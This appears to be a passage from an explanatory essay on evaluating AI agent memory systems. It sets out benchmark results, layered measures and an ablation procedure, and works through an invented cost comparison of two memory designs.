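These faults are a good reason to keep retrieval scores. Hebb Mind reports that its system found the evidence in its top ten records for 95.75% of LoCoMo's questions but answered only 74% to 78% correctly, depending on the judge. From both numbers, its developers can tell that most of the remaining failures arise after retrieval or in the scoring.

Huang and colleagues value this separation of search from answer. They also point out that some faults, such as invented memories, may not affect task accuracy until they accumulate, so a developer who watches only the success rate would discover them late.

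*WorldMemArena* is the fullest attempt to measure each stage. Its 461 tasks come with labels for the facts worth storing, the updates, the distractors and the evidence for each question. It compares ten memory systems, all with GPT-5.4-nano as the reader. Here are five of them, in percent:

| System | Facts stored | Evidence retrieved | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemGPT | 85.2 | 85.0 | 57.8 |
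| A-Mem | 52.5 | 74.2 | 54.6 |
| Vector search (Qwen3-VL) | 86.2 | 73.4 | 51.9 |
| M2A | 86.8 | 64.6 | 50.1 |
| AUGUSTUS | 84.6 | 57.3 | 42.0 |

(A-Mem can retrieve more than it stores because the first column covers every fact worth keeping, while the second covers only the evidence that the questions need.)

Across all ten systems, correct answers correlate at 0.87 with retrieved evidence and at 0.01 with stored facts. So retrieval again predicts performance well when every system uses the same reader, while a high storage score is almost useless for choosing a system.

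The choice of retrieval measure also affects which system ranks first. The evidence column shows *WorldMemArena*'s retrieval coverage, the share of the needed evidence that a judge finds anywhere in the retrieved list. MemGPT ranks first on both this measure and answer accuracy. The Qwen3-VL search ranks first on nDCG at 5 and at 10, although its answer accuracy was 6 points lower than MemGPT's.

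*WorldMemArena* improves nDCG by giving no credit for a second copy of the same evidence, but it credits each retrieved item for only one piece of evidence. If a question needs two facts and a single summary at rank 1 contains both, nDCG is 1/1.631 = 0.61, while coverage is 1. This may put systems that combine facts at a disadvantage.

One of its storage measures also needs careful interpretation. A system gets 1 for replacing an old fact, 0.5 for keeping both versions and 0 for keeping only the old one. The ten systems average between 53% and 59%, only 3 to 9 points above the 50% that a system would score if it never deleted anything.

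### Du's four layers

Du proposes reporting four groups of measures:

| Layer | Du's measures | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Task effectiveness | Success rate, factual correctness, plan completion | Whether the memory made the difference |
| Memory quality | Precision and recall of retrieved records, contradiction rate, staleness, coverage of needed facts | Whether the agent used the right record |
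| Efficiency | Latency, prompt tokens, retrieval calls, storage growth | Whether the benefit justifies the cost |
| Governance | Privacy leaks, deletion compliance, access violations | Whether people entitled to an answer still get one |

This checklist is sensible, and its governance layer covers failures that most memory benchmarks don't test for. The efficiency layer is also worth including, because in *WorldMemArena*, SimpleMem took 786 seconds per task and answered fewer questions correctly than M2A, which took 10 seconds.

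The second layer is the weak point. Du criticises precision and nDCG for ignoring what the agent does with a record, but the proposed contradiction and staleness rates ignore it too. They describe the store or the retrieved list, so they measure how often the agent faces problems, not how well it handles them. The StaleBench results with dates showed that a high staleness rate may do almost no harm.

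Du also recommends changing the write policy, retrieval strategy and compression separately to find out which one causes a gain. This is good advice, but it leaves out the reader, the model that uses the retrieved memories. Measuring how well the reader uses memory requires runs in which the evaluator controls what the reader receives.

### Four runs and four changes

The evaluator starts by running the same tasks with the same model under four conditions:

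| Condition | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| No memory | The gap between this and the real system is what the memory adds |
| Full history | If the agent still fails, missing information is not the cause |
| Correct record supplied | Remaining failures come from use, from the task itself or from the scoring |
| Real system | The gap between this and the correct record is what storage and retrieval lose together |

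*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) shows how large these gaps can be. Accuracy was 93.3% with the correct evidence, 88.8% with the full history and 68.3% with a plain search. Dedicated memory systems ranged from 41.5% (Mem0) to 88.4% (A-Mem). Retrieval therefore accounts for 25 points of the plain search's lost accuracy, while the reader, the model that answers from the retrieved text, accounts for at most 7.

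A fifth run can separate storage from retrieval. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, keep the agent's own store but replace its search with a perfect one. If $A$ is accuracy under each condition, the total loss splits into three parts:

$$1 - A_{\text{real}} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{record}})}_{\text{use}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{record}} - A_{\text{store}})}_{\text{storage}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{store}} - A_{\text{real}})}_{\text{retrieval}}$$

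The parts always add up to the total, but their labels are approximate. Zhu and colleagues treat such results as a guide to what needs repair, not as the only way to divide up the causes. The "use" part also includes scoring errors. When Yu and colleagues supplied the correct message on LoCoMo, the reader scored 75%. Correcting the judge's errors raised the score to 82%, so over a quarter of the apparent failures of use were scoring mistakes.

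An agent may also understand a record and still be unable to do the task. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) adds a condition in which the agent is also given the tools to call, their order, and the source of each detail it must fill in. This made little difference on questions about memory, nearly all of which the agent could already answer, but helped much more on tasks that required action. MERIT controls for the same problem more simply, by including tasks that need no memory.

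Giving an agent only the correct record makes using memory look easier than it is, because a real search also returns similar records. Zhu and colleagues therefore include the similar records, without marking which record is correct. Running both versions is worthwhile because the difference in results shows how much the similar records reduce performance.

Averages can hide gains and losses that cancel out, so the evaluator should also compare answers task by task. Yuan and colleagues label a memory beneficial, harmful, ignored or neutral for each question by comparing the answers with and without it. "Ignored" here means only that the answer didn't change. That also happens when the model was right without the memory, so the share of "ignored" labels isn't the same as an ignore rate.

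The second half of the procedure makes four changes, each in its own copy of the memory so that they don't interfere. Each needs a matching check for the opposite error:

| Change | What the agent should do | Check for the opposite error |
|---|---|---|
| Change one fact | Act on the new value | Facts that didn't change stay the same |
| Insert one conflict that nothing settles | Ask, or mention the conflict | It doesn't ask when a date settles the conflict |
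| Request one deletion | Stop revealing the detail, however someone asks | It keeps related details that nobody asked to delete |
| Ask as an unauthorised person | Withhold the information | The authorised person still gets it |

Comparing the agent's behaviour before and after each change isolates its response to that change. The evaluator must first confirm that the agent knew the fact, because an agent that never stored Dana's old address would pass the deletion test without deleting anything. For deletion, the evaluator should also inspect the store, its summaries and its logs. If one of these tests finds a problem, contamination at k, Memora's score and GateMem's score can provide more detail.

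An evaluation can itself be faulty. Before their main experiments, Goyal and Ray checked that scores fell when they removed the memory, recovered when they supplied the right evidence, and declined as they corrupted the store. These checks exposed four bugs. Their results also show why a change of model calls for a new evaluation. Accuracy rose by 10 points when one model took over another's notes, but fell by 13 when the two models swapped roles.

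### Two systems with the same nDCG

Suppose a developer runs this procedure on two memory systems that use the same model. Archive keeps every record and returns old versions along with new ones. Register overwrites old values and filters records by who is asking. All the numbers in this example are invented, and all except nDCG are percentages:

| Test | Archive | Register |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG at 5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
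| Ordinary requests, no memory | 20 | 20 |
| Ordinary requests, full history | 93 | 93 |
| Ordinary requests, correct record supplied | 95 | 95 |
| Ordinary requests, perfect search of the system's own store | 94 | 86 |
| Ordinary requests, real system | 90 | 84 |
| Acts on the new value of a changed fact | 70 | 96 |
| Answers a question about the past correctly | 92 | 10 |
| Asks about or mentions an unsettled conflict | 55 | 30 |
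| Reveals a deleted detail | 12 | 1 |
| Gives information to an unauthorised person | 9 | 1 |

nDCG is the same because the evaluator calculated it from the records in each system's own store and marked old versions as relevant. On ordinary requests, Register loses 9 points in storage and only 2 in retrieval, so its developer should improve what it saves. Archive loses 1 point in storage and 4 in retrieval.

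Now suppose Dana's shop expects the following mix of requests. An ordinary failure costs a dollar of staff time, a parcel sent to an old address costs \$15, and a leaked door code costs \$200:

| Kind of request | Requests | Cost per failure | Archive failures | Register failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 850 | \$1 | 85 | 136 |
| A fact has changed | 100 | \$15 | 30 | 4 |
| About the past | 30 | \$1 | 2.4 | 27 |
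| From an unauthorised person | 20 | \$200 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Total failures | 1,000 | | 119 | 167 |
| Total cost | | | \$897 | \$263 |

Archive has the higher success rate, 88% against 83%, but its failures cost over three times as much as Register's. Register would be cheaper even if nobody unauthorised ever asked, as long as a misdirected parcel cost more than about \$3.

A bookkeeper who works alone might choose Archive instead. Suppose 700 of the bookkeeper's 1,000 requests are ordinary, 50 concern changed facts and 250 are about the past. Each mistake costs a dollar because the bookkeeper notices and corrects it. Archive's failures then cost \$105 and Register's \$339, mostly because Register has overwritten the history that the bookkeeper needs.

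The shop may also have requirements that no saving can offset. If the law requires it to erase customers' data on request, Archive is unacceptable until its developer fixes deletion. The other results suggest that the developer could also show the reader the date of each address and filter records by who is asking. If these changes brought Archive's results for changed facts and unauthorised requests level with Register's, and the filter didn't also turn away couriers who need the door code, Archive's failures would cost the shop about \$187 per 1,000 requests, less than Register's.
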